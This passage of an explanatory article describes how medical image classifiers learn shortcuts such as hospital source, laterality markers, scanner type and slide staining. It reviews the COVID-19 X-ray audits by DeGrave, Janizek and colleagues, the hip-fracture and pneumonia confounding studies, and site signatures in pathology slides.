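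The experiments did not test X-rays, but the results suggest why a model trained on X-rays would tend to rely on cues to an image's source. A hospital's usual brightness and cropping affect the whole image, and printed letters have sharp edges, but ground-glass haze is faint, varies in shape, and may cover only a small part of the lungs.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability rose as its correlation with the label increased, so the two properties may be hard to separate in practice. When a bird dataset contained more than one shortcut, the availability measure also missed one that the network learned later. Images from two hospitals usually differ in many ways, so removing the most obvious difference may leave others.

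A network's architecture also affects which cues it learns, at least in some artificial tasks. Paren built cues from hidden sets of binary digits, where the label depended on whether the number of ones was odd or even. Longer strings made a cue less available. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, coped well with noisy cues but had difficulty learning complicated ones, even when these were highly predictive. Plain fully connected networks had the opposite strengths. However, the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters, which made the comparison uneven. Neither type is the convolutional kind that DeGrave and his co-authors trained.

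### When more data helps

More data can sometimes move a network away from a shortcut. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model training as a search for the shortest description of the data. The total length for *N* images is

*L* + *N* × *D*,

where *L* is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and *D* is the average number of extra bits per image needed to correct its predictions. With few images, *L* dominates and a simple rule is best. With many images, *D* dominates and the most accurate rule is best, however complicated it is.

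Suppose the lung rule, based on haze, were always right and the source rule, based on lettering, were right 95% of the time. Correcting the source rule's errors would take about 0.29 bits per image. If the lung rule took 1,000 more bits to describe, the source rule would have the shorter total up to about 3,500 images, and the lung rule would have it after that. In the original example, where confounding is perfect, the source rule is both simpler and more accurate. The lung rule needs 0.72 extra bits per image, so the gap between their totals grows with every image developers add.

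More data can even lead a network to use a shortcut. Marty and colleagues added small watermarks to images of coloured digits. The watermarks predicted the labels better than the digits did, but a network had to memorise many patterns to use them. With a moderate amount of data, networks relied on the shapes of the digits, and with more data they switched to the watermarks. Across all the experiments, the dataset sizes at which networks changed cues correlated closely with the theory's predictions (*r* = 0.976). However, the theory assumes each rule uses separate cues, while real networks shifted gradually and mixed cues. In medicine, a faint trace of a particular X-ray machine might likewise do little harm in a small study but become a shortcut in a very large one.

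### Underspecification

Now suppose haze indicated disease correctly 100% of the time and the confounding were still perfect. The source rule, the lung rule and many mixtures of the two would all make no errors on the internal data, but at the new hospital they might find anywhere from none to all of the sick patients.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models with equally good internal scores. The paper distinguishes this from a structural conflict, in which a model has to use the spurious cue to get the best internal score. The original hospital example, where haze gives the right answer only 80% of the time, is a structural conflict, so a safer model would get a lower internal score. With underspecification, a safer model could score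 just as well, but developers couldn't identify it from the internal test.

The same ambiguity arises in an epidemic model that has no neural network. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of *β* − 1/*D*, where *β* is the transmission rate and *D* is how long people stay infectious. A *β* of 0.5 per day with a *D* of 4 days gives a growth rate of 0.25 per day, and so does a *β* of 0.35 with a *D* of 10 days. Both pairs fit the early case counts equally well, but in the standard model, about 15% of the population would be infected at the peak with the first pair and 36% with the second. D'Amour and colleagues found pairs whose predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude.

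They also trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, using the same data and methods and changing only the random numbers that set some of the starting weights. The models had similar AUCs on the standard test set. On 287 images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data, their AUCs varied more, and a statistical test suggested that the smaller sample was not the only reason (*p* = 0.007). Two of the models gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four camera types in the training data, but the reliability of their probabilities clearly differed for the new type.

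The evidence from ten skin-disease classifiers was weaker. Their accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, but chance could explain the variation for most of these types. The differences seemed systematic for only one type, a darker one (*p* = 0.03), and D'Amour and colleagues describe that analysis as exploratory.

These results could be consistent with Shah's, in which every network learned the same easy cue. One cue may have been far easier than the others in Shah's datasets, while the medical images may have offered several cues of similar difficulty, so that small chance differences in training determined which one each network learned. An audit of one trained classifier may therefore not apply to another, even if the same program trained both on the same images.

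## The COVID-19 X-ray models and the audit that found their shortcuts

In the first months of the pandemic, public collections held only a few hundred chest X-rays of patients with COVID-19, but hundreds of thousands from earlier years. Developers who wanted a classifier quickly combined a small set of X-rays from infected patients with a large, older set from everyone else, so the source of an image predicted its label almost perfectly.

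### COVIDx and COVID-Net

Wang, Lin and Wong (2020) described one of the most popular of these models in *COVID-Net*. They trained it on COVIDx, a dataset they built from five public repositories. It had 13,975 images from 13,870 patients, but only 358 of the images came from the 266 patients with COVID-19. Another 5,538 patients had pneumonia from other causes, and 8,066 had no pneumonia. The table shows which repositories supplied which patients.

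| Repository | COVID-19 | Other pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 Image Data Collection | yes | yes | no |
| Figure 1 COVID-19 dataset | yes | no | no |
| ActualMed COVID-19 dataset | yes | no | no |
| COVID-19 radiography database | yes | no | no |
| RSNA Pneumonia Detection Challenge | no | yes | yes |

Every image of a patient without pneumonia came from the RSNA challenge, a machine-learning contest whose organisers took their images from a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection. The RSNA images included no COVID-19 patients, so a network could separate infected patients from those without pneumonia just by recognising RSNA images. Only the COVID-19 Image Data Collection supplied both infected patients and patients with other kinds of pneumonia. Its organisers gathered many of the images from websites and from figures in scientific papers, so some were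 cropped or had arrows on them.

COVID-Net sorts images into three classes: COVID-19, other infection and no infection. Wang and her co-authors drafted a network by hand, then ran a program that searched for a better design. They required its sensitivity and positive predictive value (the share of positive results that are correct) for COVID-19 to both be at least 80%. Because infected patients were rare, they also adjusted the mix of classes in each batch of training images.

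On held-out COVIDx images, COVID-Net was 93.3% accurate, compared with 90.6% and 83.0% for two standard networks. Its sensitivity for COVID-19 was 91.0% and its positive predictive value was 98.9%. The experienced radiologist in Milan had a sensitivity of 79%, and 21% of the infected patients there had no visible changes on their first X-ray. A classifier that relied on visible changes alone could hardly have found 91% of those patients. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because images chosen for scientific papers probably show clearer disease than those of typical emergency patients.

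Wang and colleagues used an explanation method called GSInquire to check whether COVID-Net was reaching correct results for the wrong reasons. GSInquire feeds an image to the network, observes how the network's parts respond, and marks the areas that were critical to the result. In example X-rays from several COVID-19 patients, these areas were mainly in the lungs. The researchers concluded that COVID-Net did not rely on improper information, such as markings on the image or objects outside the body.

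The check was too limited to support that conclusion. Janizek told the Allen School that a system may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that problems become clear only across many. The published examples also showed only infected patients, but a network that has learned to recognise the repository of healthy patients' X-rays can diagnose COVID-19 by elimination. Even when a network relies on the lung area, it may be responding to the contrast or sharpness of one repository's images rather than to haze.

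The developers themselves called COVID-Net "by no means a production-ready solution".

### Recognising the source with the lungs blacked out

A simple way to test whether a dataset offers a shortcut is to hide the disease and see what a network can still learn. In the spring of 2020, Maguolo and Nanni (2020) did this with four collections in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*. They used the COVID-19 Image Data Collection, which then had 144 suitable images; the NIH collection; a large collection called CheXpert; and a set of children's X-rays from Kaggle, a website for data-science contests.

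They resized each X-ray so that its shorter side was 360 pixels and placed a black square over the centre. The largest square was 300 pixels wide, which covers 69% of a square image and most of the lungs. They then trained AlexNet, an older and simpler network than DenseNet-121, to tell which collection each image came from. As far as the records allowed, they kept each doctor's COVID-19 images together in one part of the data, so that the network could not score well just by recognising a particular hospital.

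The table gives the AUCs for telling the COVID-19 repository from each of the other collections.

| Black square | COVID-19 vs NIH | COVID-19 vs CheXpert | COVID-19 vs Kaggle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 pixels | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.993 |
| 270 pixels | 0.921 | 0.965 | 0.990 |
| 240 pixels, with contrast adjusted and edges cropped | 0.921 | 0.957 | 0.974 |

For comparison, Maguolo and Nanni cite an AUC of 0.76 for a well-known network that detected pneumonia with the lungs in full view.

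The edges of the lungs, which COVID-19 often affects, might still have been visible around the black square. That cannot explain the whole result, because the network separated the three older collections from one another even more easily, with AUCs of at least 0.990, and none of them contained COVID-19 patients. Adjusting the contrast and cropping the images did little to hide their source.

The COVID-19 repository was the hardest of the four to recognise. With the largest square, the network correctly identified only 88 of the repository's 144 images. The AUCs were still high because the network seldom mistook other images for COVID-19 ones.

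In a second experiment, the network only had to separate COVID-19 images from all the others, and the uninfected test patients came from a collection left out of the training data. According to the paper's description of the method, the black square was applied here too, so a fair test should have produced an AUC of about 0.5. The AUC was 0.68 when the left-out collection was NIH, 0.62 when it was CheXpert, and 0.36 when it was Kaggle.

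An AUC of 0.36 means the network usually gave higher COVID-19 scores to the uninfected children than to the infected patients. Maguolo and Nanni suggest the network had learned the look of the NIH and CheXpert images and treated everything else as COVID-19. The COVID-19 images came from doctors around the world and had no common look. Some resembled the NIH or CheXpert images and got low scores, while the children's X-rays resembled neither and got high scores. The network labeled nearly all the test images "COVID-19".

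The experiments show that these data contained a shortcut, not that any published model used it. But the results of other studies that Maguolo and Nanni reviewed are consistent with some models having done so. Narin and colleagues reported 98% accuracy with 50 infected patients from the COVID-19 repository and 50 healthy ones from the Kaggle collection, so their network could have passed the test by telling adults from children. Castiglioni and colleagues, who collected their own images of infected and healthy patients, reported an AUC of only 0.80.

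Tabik and colleagues used a new Spanish dataset and a method meant to suppress differences between sources. They reported accuracies of 97% for severe cases, 88% for moderate ones and 66% for mild ones, and their network could not detect infection at all in patients without symptoms. This decline is expected if a model relies on changes in the lungs, but there is no reason to expect it if the model recognises hospitals.

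### The audit's two datasets

DeGrave and colleagues investigated whether models built in the usual way relied on shortcuts. Their paper appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2021, but all the results here come from the October 2020 preprint. DeGrave told Physics World that developers had published instructions for making their models instead of the trained models, so the team had to build its own versions. The preprint's findings therefore apply to COVID-Net only by analogy, but the analogy is close because the team's first dataset drew on the same COVID-19 repository and NIH collection as COVID-Net's.

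The preprint calls this first dataset Dataset I. Dataset II was meant to be fairer. Both of its repositories, PadChest and BIMCV-COVID-19+, came from the Valencia region of Spain and were created by the same research team, so they were expected to have fewer differences between them.

| | Dataset I: NIH | Dataset I: COVID-19 repository | Dataset II: PadChest | Dataset II: BIMCV-COVID-19+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
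| Images | 112,120 | 408 | 96,270 | 1,596 |
| Patients | 30,805 | 262 | 63,939 | 1,015 |
| Images labelled COVID-19 | 0 | 312 | 0 | 1,596 |
| AP view (beam enters from the front) | 40.0% | 26.0% | 4.7% | 58.1% |
| Women | 43.5% | 35.8% | 50.9% | 43.2% |
| Mean age | 46.9 | 57.0 | 65.5 | 61.2 |

Using one region did not remove the confounding. All the infected patients in Dataset II came from BIMCV-COVID-19+ and all the uninfected ones from PadChest, so knowing an image's repository was still enough to know its diagnosis. Dataset II was even more confounded in this respect than Dataset I, whose COVID-19 repository included 96 images without the disease. The Spanish repositories also covered different periods, and PadChest came from a single hospital while BIMCV-COVID-19+ came from several.

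### Performance on the other dataset

The team trained five DenseNet-121 models on different random divisions of each dataset. They tested each model on held-out images from its own dataset and on images from the other dataset (the external test). The table gives the average AUCs, and its last column shows how much of the models' advantage over guessing (an AUC of 0.5) disappeared in the external test.

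| Training data | Internal AUC | External AUC | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 0.992 | 0.76 | 47% |
| Dataset II | 0.995 | 0.70 | 60% |

For Dataset I, the calculation is (0.992 − 0.76)/(0.992 − 0.5) = 0.47. The team was referring to this loss when it said that the models lost half their performance. The university's announcement described it as a halving of accuracy, which is a different measure.

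The five models in each set scored almost the same on the internal test (standard deviation 0.006 or less) but varied more on the external test (0.04 or 0.05). This suggests that the models had learned different things despite their nearly equal internal scores. D'Amour and his co-authors found a similar pattern in their eye-disease models.

The result for Dataset II is relevant to a disagreement with Maguolo and Nanni, who had suggested looking for images of uninfected patients that resembled those in the COVID-19 repository. The models trained on Dataset II, which came from two Spanish repositories, lost more of their advantage than the models trained on Dataset I. Making two sources more alike removes some shortcuts, but a network can still separate them if one consistent difference remains.

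### Other explanations for the drop

A drop in AUC can have other causes, and DeGrave and colleagues tested three. One possibility was that their network was so complex that it picked up irrelevant details. To check this, they trained two simpler models, AlexNet and a logistic regression that combined 1,024 general image features. Neither had an external AUC above 0.70, so using a simpler model did not help.

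Predicting 14 other chest findings might have made the original network worse at detecting COVID-19, so the team trained a version that predicted only COVID-19. Its AUC fell from 0.990 to 0.74 when they trained it on Dataset I, and from 0.998 to 0.62 on Dataset II.

The most serious alternative explanation was that "COVID-19" meant something different in the two datasets. Infected patients in scientific papers probably had visible disease, but the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some of those patients may have had normal lungs. This difference could make a model perform worse on the other dataset even if it used the right signs. The team therefore relabelled the Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of COVID-19. Models trained on the new labels had an internal AUC of 0.973 and an external AUC of 0.74.

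The gap persisted, as the team reports, but it shrank from about 0.30 to 0.23. The external scores varied enough that this change could be due to chance, or the labels may explain a small part of the gap. The relabelling also did not match patients by severity of illness. Infected patients in published figures may have had more advanced disease than the Spanish patients, even when a radiologist could see changes in both groups. The external test therefore gives good reason to suspect shortcuts but cannot identify them.

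### Saliency maps

The team used saliency maps, which show how much each pixel in an image influenced a model's output. They made the maps with Expected Gradients, a method that Janizek and Lee had helped develop.

The simplest kind of saliency map measures how much the output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. Such a map can miss important features. Suppose a marker gradually appears on an image, and the log odds of COVID-19 rise by 5 by the time the marker is half visible, then stay level. Once the marker is fully visible, changing it slightly has no effect, so the map would show it as unimportant.

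Expected Gradients avoids this problem by measuring the effect at many points between the image and a reference image. For an image *x* and its pixel *i*, the importance score is

*φ*ᵢ(*x*) = E[(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∂*f*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ].

Here *f* is the model's output and *x*′ is a reference image, which the team drew at random from the images of uninfected patients in the training data. The number *α*, chosen at random between 0 and 1, sets how far to blend from the reference image towards *x*. The program computes the gradient for the blended image and multiplies it by the difference in brightness between *x* and *x*′ at that pixel. E is the average over many reference images and values of *α*.

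In the marker example, if brightness goes from 0 in the reference image to 1 in the finished image, the gradient is 10 over the first half of the blend and 0 over the second, so its average is 5. Multiplying this average by the change in brightness gives a score of 5, which is the marker's full effect. In general, all the pixel scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its average output for the reference images.

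Other researchers had criticised saliency maps for often failing to highlight disease in medical images. DeGrave and his co-authors suspected that the maps were correct and the models were not using signs of disease. To test the maps, they took 100 images that their model had classified as uninfected and replaced the 10% of pixels with the highest saliency scores with pixels from an average COVID-19 image. This changed the model's output more than replacing the same number of random pixels did, so the highlighted pixels did affect its output.

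The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted laterality markers, which differed in style between infected and uninfected patients' images, and arrows that appeared only in the COVID-19 repository of Dataset I. They also highlighted the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. In one infected patient's X-ray, the map highlighted the bottom corners most strongly, and in another it highlighted only the diaphragm. Radiologists do not routinely use these regions to look for COVID-19, and the team thought the highlighting there probably reflected differences in how patients stood and whether the beam entered from the front or the back.

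### Converting uninfected images into infected ones

A saliency map shows which parts of an image affect a model's output, but not what the model responds to in those parts. The team therefore also used CycleGAN, a method that learns to convert one kind of image into another. They trained it to make X-rays of uninfected patients look like those of infected patients, and vice versa, to see what changed.

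CycleGAN trains four networks together. One generator, *G*, converts an uninfected image *x* into an infected-looking one, and another, *F*, converts an infected image *y* in the opposite direction. Each generator has an opponent called a discriminator, which estimates the probability that an image is real rather than converted. For *G* and its discriminator *D*, the adversarial loss is

E[ln *D*(*y*)] + E[ln(1 − *D*(*G*(*x*)))].

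The discriminator learns to increase this total and the generator learns to reduce it. If the discriminator gives real images a 0.9 probability of being real and converted ones 0.1, the total is −0.21. If the generator improves until the discriminator gives both kinds 0.5, the total falls to −1.39.

With this loss alone, *G* could replace every patient's X-ray with a convincing picture of someone else. CycleGAN therefore adds a cycle loss,

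E[|*F*(*G*(*x*)) − *x*|] + E[|*G*(*F*(*y*)) − *y*|],

where the vertical bars stand for the total difference between two images across all their pixels. This loss is small only if converting an image and then converting it back restores the original, so the generators have to preserve most of the patient's anatomy. The full objective adds the adversarial losses for both directions to the cycle loss. Training took about a week for each dataset.

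The converted images differed from the originals in both signs of disease and shortcuts. The generators whitened both lungs to add COVID-19 and darkened them to remove it, which matches what radiologists look for. They also frequently added or removed laterality markers and annotations, and they changed the brightness of the image borders.

CycleGAN had learned the differences between two repositories, but the classifiers might not have used all of those differences, so the team tested the classifiers on the converted images. Measured against the original labels, the AUC dropped from 0.991 to 0.14 for Dataset I and from 0.995 to 0.11 for Dataset II. In most pairs of one COVID-positive and one COVID-negative patient, the classifiers now gave the negative patient the higher score. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that CycleGAN had altered most of the features their classifiers used. However,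 it had altered both the lungs and the markers, so the drop does not show which of them the classifiers relied on.

### Swapped markers and moved shoulders

To separate the causes, the team edited X-rays by hand to make counterfactual images, which are altered in one respect to see whether a model's output changes. They swapped the laterality markers between one infected and one uninfected patient's X-rays. In other images, they copied the shoulders and collarbones of uninfected patients into the top corners, because infected patients' shoulders tended to be nearer the top of the image.

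Any edit may disturb a network a little, so the team also made 1,000 random edits for each test, using patches of the same size. They calculated a *p*-value as (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of random edits and *r* is the number that had a larger effect in the same direction. The last column of the table gives *r*, calculated from the published *p*-values, and the probabilities are converted from the published log odds.

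| Edit | Log odds of COVID-19 | Probability of COVID-19 | Random edits with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected patient, marker from the uninfected patient | 10.00 → 4.37 | 99.995% → 98.8% | 0 of 1,000 |
| Uninfected patient, marker from the infected patient | −13.86 → −0.01 | 0.0001% → 49.8% | 4 of 1,000 |
| Uninfected patient, shoulders in top corners | −11.24 → −4.77 | 0.0013% → 0.8% | 4 of 1,000 |
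| Another uninfected patient, shoulders in top corners | −8.75 → −3.33 | 0.016% → 3.5% | 6 of 1,000 |

The marker swap is the preprint's most direct evidence of shortcuts. The uninfected patient's lungs did not change, but the new marker raised the estimated probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to almost one in two.

None of the four edits changed the diagnosis at a cut-off of 50%. The infected patient's result stayed strongly positive even with the uninfected patient's marker, so other features of the image, whether signs of disease or other shortcuts, were enough to support it. But a hospital might use a lower cut-off, because only about 0.3% of the images in Dataset I were positive, and a model trained on such data may give low probabilities even to patients who deserve attention. At a cut-off of 10%, swapping the marker alone would have turned the uninfected patient's result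 positive.

In another pair of images, the team swapped markers that the saliency maps had not highlighted. This changed the log odds by only 0.01 and 0.09, no more than random edits typically did. The result supports the saliency maps' identification of which markers mattered, and it shows that the models did not rely on markers in every image. The *p*-values compare different edits to the same X-ray, so they do not measure how many patients a marker would affect. To estimate that, the team would have had to swap markers in a large random sample.

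### How much of the performance came from disease

DeGrave and colleagues concluded that "only a minority" of their models' performance came from detecting COVID-19 in the lungs. They reasoned that half of the performance depended on shortcuts that failed on the other dataset, and that some of the rest probably depended on shortcuts that still worked there.

By the measure in the earlier table, the models trained on Dataset I kept 53% of their advantage over guessing, so at least some of that 53% would have to come from shortcuts for the conclusion to hold. The models trained on Dataset II kept only 40%, already less than half.

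However, these percentages depend on how one measures performance. If the scores of infected and uninfected patients form two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.992 means that the centres of the curves are 3.4 standard deviations apart, and an AUC of 0.76 means that they are 1.0 apart. By this measure, the models trained on Dataset I lost 71% of their performance rather than 47%, and those trained on Dataset II lost 80% rather than 60%. Neither measure is the correct one, because performance does not divide naturally into a share for each cue.

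An external AUC can also understate what a model has learned about the disease. In the invented example of two hospitals with different lettering, a combined classifier used both the lettering and haze in the lungs. The haze alone gave an AUC of 0.80. Suppose this classifier is used at a new hospital where each kind of lettering appears on half of the patients' X-rays, regardless of their health. In half of all pairs of an infected and an uninfected patient, the lettering is the same, so the haze determines which patient scores higher, and the AUC is 0.80. In the other half, the lettering determines which patient scores higher and is right only half the time, so the AUC is 0.50. The overall AUC is therefore (0.80 + 0.50)/2 = 0.65, even though the classifier still detects haze as well as before.

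The experiments firmly establish that shortcuts had a large influence on these models. Disease plausibly contributed only a minority of their performance, but that share is inferred from AUCs, not measured.

### Why a good external score is not proof

DeGrave and colleagues warn that an external AUC can also overstate how much a model has learned about the disease, because some shortcuts work in both datasets. Their networks for recognising a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam had AUCs of about 0.95 or higher even on the dataset they weren't trained on. The researchers also averaged the images in each repository and found that infected and uninfected patients were positioned differently, in a similar way in both datasets.

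These attributes could have raised the external AUC only if they were linked to COVID-19 in the same direction in both datasets. The preprint's counts are enough to check this for sex and beam direction, if we treat each repository as a single group and ignore the 96 images without COVID-19 in the smaller repository of Dataset I.

In both datasets, the share of men was about 7.7 percentage points higher in the COVID-19 repositories. A classifier that recognised sex perfectly and used nothing else would therefore have an AUC of 0.5 + 0.077/2, or about 0.54. Sex could have helped the models a little on the external test, but it cannot by itself explain an AUC of 0.76 or 0.70.

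Beam direction was linked to COVID-19 in opposite ways in the two datasets. Front-to-back (AP) images were less common among the COVID-19 images than among the others in Dataset I (26% against 40%) but much more common in Dataset II (58% against 5%). A classifier that used only the Dataset I pattern would have an AUC of 0.57 on Dataset I but 0.23 on Dataset II. In these data, relying on beam direction would therefore have widened the gap between the internal and external test results rather than hidden the shortcut. The team's warning could still apply to two hospitals that both use portable front-to-back machines for their sickest patients.

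Positioning is the shortcut most likely to have still worked on the external test. The difference in positioning appeared in both datasets, and when the team edited single images to move the shoulders, the output changed. The preprint gives no estimate of how much positioning contributed to the external AUC. To find out how much came from the lungs, the team would have had to compare infected and uninfected patients of the same sex, X-rayed from the same direction and in the same position.

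## Shortcuts from equipment, recruitment and earlier care

Researchers can check whether a model detects disease or relies on shortcuts by comparing sick and healthy patients who are alike in other respects. The COVID-19 audit did not do this, but studies of hip X-rays and of voice and cough recordings did, and in both cases most of the model's apparent skill disappeared. The hip model relied on traces of patients' symptoms and of hospital routines, including which scanner the hospital used. The audio model seems to have picked up symptoms, which were unusually common among infected volunteers because of how they joined the study. Other models respond to signs of treatment, such as a chest tube inserted after doctors have diagnosed a collapsed lung.

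### Hospitals with different pneumonia rates

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Of the Mount Sinai images, 34.2% were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana ones. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff used for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The program that labelled the Mount Sinai images also counted pneumonia as present whenever a radiologist's report raised it as a possibility.

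The team trained a DenseNet-121, the design that DeGrave and his co-authors later used, on the Mount Sinai and NIH images together.

| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH combined | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana (external test) | 0.815 |

The model did much better on the combined images than on those of either hospital alone because the AUC compares random pairs of sick and healthy patients. Judging by the hospitals' overall pneumonia rates, about 92% of the sick patients in the combined test came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the healthy ones from the NIH. Nearly three-quarters of the pairs therefore matched a sick Mount Sinai patient with a healthy NIH patient, and a model could order those correctly just by recognising the hospitals. Given its scores within each hospital, the model must have ordered almost all of these pairs correctly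 to reach 0.931. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861.

The model read X-rays about as well in Indiana as it did within Mount Sinai. Its score fell from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana because the combined score had exaggerated its ability.

To test this explanation, Zech and his co-authors built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5%, but they varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

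| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | Internal AUC | External AUC (Indiana) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the models did on the internal test. When pneumonia was equally common at the hospitals, the gap between internal and external scores almost vanished. The models probably learned to raise or lower every score according to the hospital and then adjust it for the appearance of the lungs. The evidence that this made them worse in Indiana is weaker, because only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia and the uncertainty ranges of the external scores overlap.

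A separate network, trained to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. The metal tokens in Bell and Wang's example come from this experiment. The pneumonia model could have used the tokens as a cue, but Zech and colleagues did not measure how much it did. Covering the tokens would not have hidden the source, because when the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

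A model trained at a single hospital can still learn shortcuts from the equipment. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images. Since 41.1% of the ward patients and 32.8% of the emergency patients had pneumonia, a model could use the type of machine as a weak shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

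### Matching patients with and without hip fractures

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues studied 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai's hospitals, with detailed records for each. About 3% of the X-rays showed a fracture. The researchers used a network trained on ordinary photographs to turn each X-ray into 2,048 numbers, which they condensed into ten. They trained simple statistical models to predict 20 things from those ten numbers, including whether there was a fracture, the patient's traits and details of how the hospital had handled the case.

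All 20 predictions were better than chance. The models distinguished the two most common scanner models perfectly (AUC 1.00). They identified whether a doctor had marked the X-ray order as a priority (0.79) about as well as they detected a fracture (0.78).

To find out whether the fracture model was using these other details, the team tested it on several sets of X-rays. Each set contained the same 207 X-rays with fractures and a similar number without, but the team chose those without fractures in different ways.

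| How the researchers chose X-rays without fractures | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Patients of similar age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also similar in body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also similar in scanner, department, priority and other hospital details | 0.52 |

After the fullest matching, the model did no better than guessing (the 95% confidence interval for its AUC was 0.46 to 0.58). It had probably learned which combinations of patient and hospital routine were associated with fractures. The hospital details alone predicted fractures better than the image did, with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve the predictions.

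Matching only for age and sex, as researchers often do, would not have revealed the problem. But the model's design may have made it unusually dependent on shortcuts. The ten numbers captured the biggest differences between images, and the scanner was the best predictor of eight of those numbers. The team had also shrunk the X-rays to 299 pixels across, which could blur a thin fracture line, and the training set contained only 572 images with fractures. Badgeley and his co-authors chose this simple approach so they could train and compare many models.

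A better model, from Gale and colleagues in Australia, used one network to find the hip joint and another to look for a fracture in a detailed close-up of it. When Badgeley and colleagues repeated the matching on that model's results, its AUC stayed at 0.99. They had fewer patient and hospital details to match, so this test was less thorough. The Australian data also came only from emergency patients and had more reliable labels, so it isn't clear how much of the difference was due to the close-up.

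When a doctor and a model both rely on the same evidence, as in the earlier example of the patient over 65, that evidence can be counted twice. In a test on the Mount Sinai data, a program standing in for the doctor combined the image model's score with the patient's traits as if they were independent, and reached an AUC of 0.84. A model that accounted for the overlap reached 0.86. The traits alone gave 0.79, so the image score still helped, but double counting reduced its benefit.

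### How a laboratory stains its slides

Pathologists diagnose most cancers from thin slices of tissue stained with two dyes, hematoxylin and eosin. The colours in the digitised slides vary with the laboratory's dye recipe, the time the tissue spends in each dye, and the scanner.

In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (2021), Howard, Dolezal and colleagues studied slides from more than 3,000 patients with six types of cancer. The slides came from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection to which many hospitals contributed. A network could identify which hospital a slide came from with an AUC of 0.964 to 0.998, depending on the cancer. A network given only clinical facts about the patients averaged 0.623, so the hospitals differed much more in how their slides looked than in the patients they treated. Standard methods for evening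 out the slides' colours reduced the image-based network's accuracy only modestly.

The team then measured whether this affected other predictions. They trained models to predict 58 features of the patients and tumours, such as gene mutations and survival. For each one, they divided the data into three parts, trained on two and tested on the third, repeating this until they had tested on every part. In the usual version, all three parts contained slides from the same hospitals. In a stricter version, they put all of each hospital's slides into one part, so the models were always tested on slides from hospitals not in their training data.

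Under the usual test, the models could predict 56 of the features. Under the stricter test, the AUC fell for 51 of them, and 20 were no longer detectable.

| Feature | AUC, same hospitals | AUC, hospitals kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| *RHOA* mutation, head and neck cancer | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| Survival for three years without progression, squamous lung cancer | 0.589 | 0.485 |
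| Mucinous tumour type, bowel cancer | 0.788 | 0.712 |

For the top three rows, the models had probably learned something like "slides stained this way come from a hospital where this feature is common". Performance fell less for features that pathologists can see in the tissue itself. It hardly changed for telling apart the two main types of breast cancer or for predicting tumour grade in head and neck cancer.

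Some TCGA models may still be useful despite these results, since the average fall was only 0.069. Some of the mutations were so rare that their scores could vary by chance. Howard and his co-authors also point out that keeping hospitals apart can hide a real biological link if it occurs at only one of them.

Training a network on cancer slides can make it easier to tell from its features which hospital a slide came from. *Biased data, biased AI* compared two networks with the same structure on 8,579 TCGA slides from more than 140 institutions. Features from the network trained on non-medical pictures identified a slide's source with 70% accuracy, while features from the network trained to classify cancers in TCGA did so with more than 86% accuracy. The second network may have learned to recognise hospitals because that helped it classify the cancers, or it may have become better at representing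 stained tissue in general.

Pathology foundation models, large networks that developers train on many slides and then adapt to particular tasks, have the same problem. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten of them using a robustness index, which compares how strongly a model's features reflect biology with how strongly they reflect the hospital. According to the summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for prostate cancer models, only Virchow2 scored above 1, meaning that its features reflected biology more strongly than the hospital. For nine of the ten models, researchers could predict the hospital from the features with 93% to 99% accuracy.

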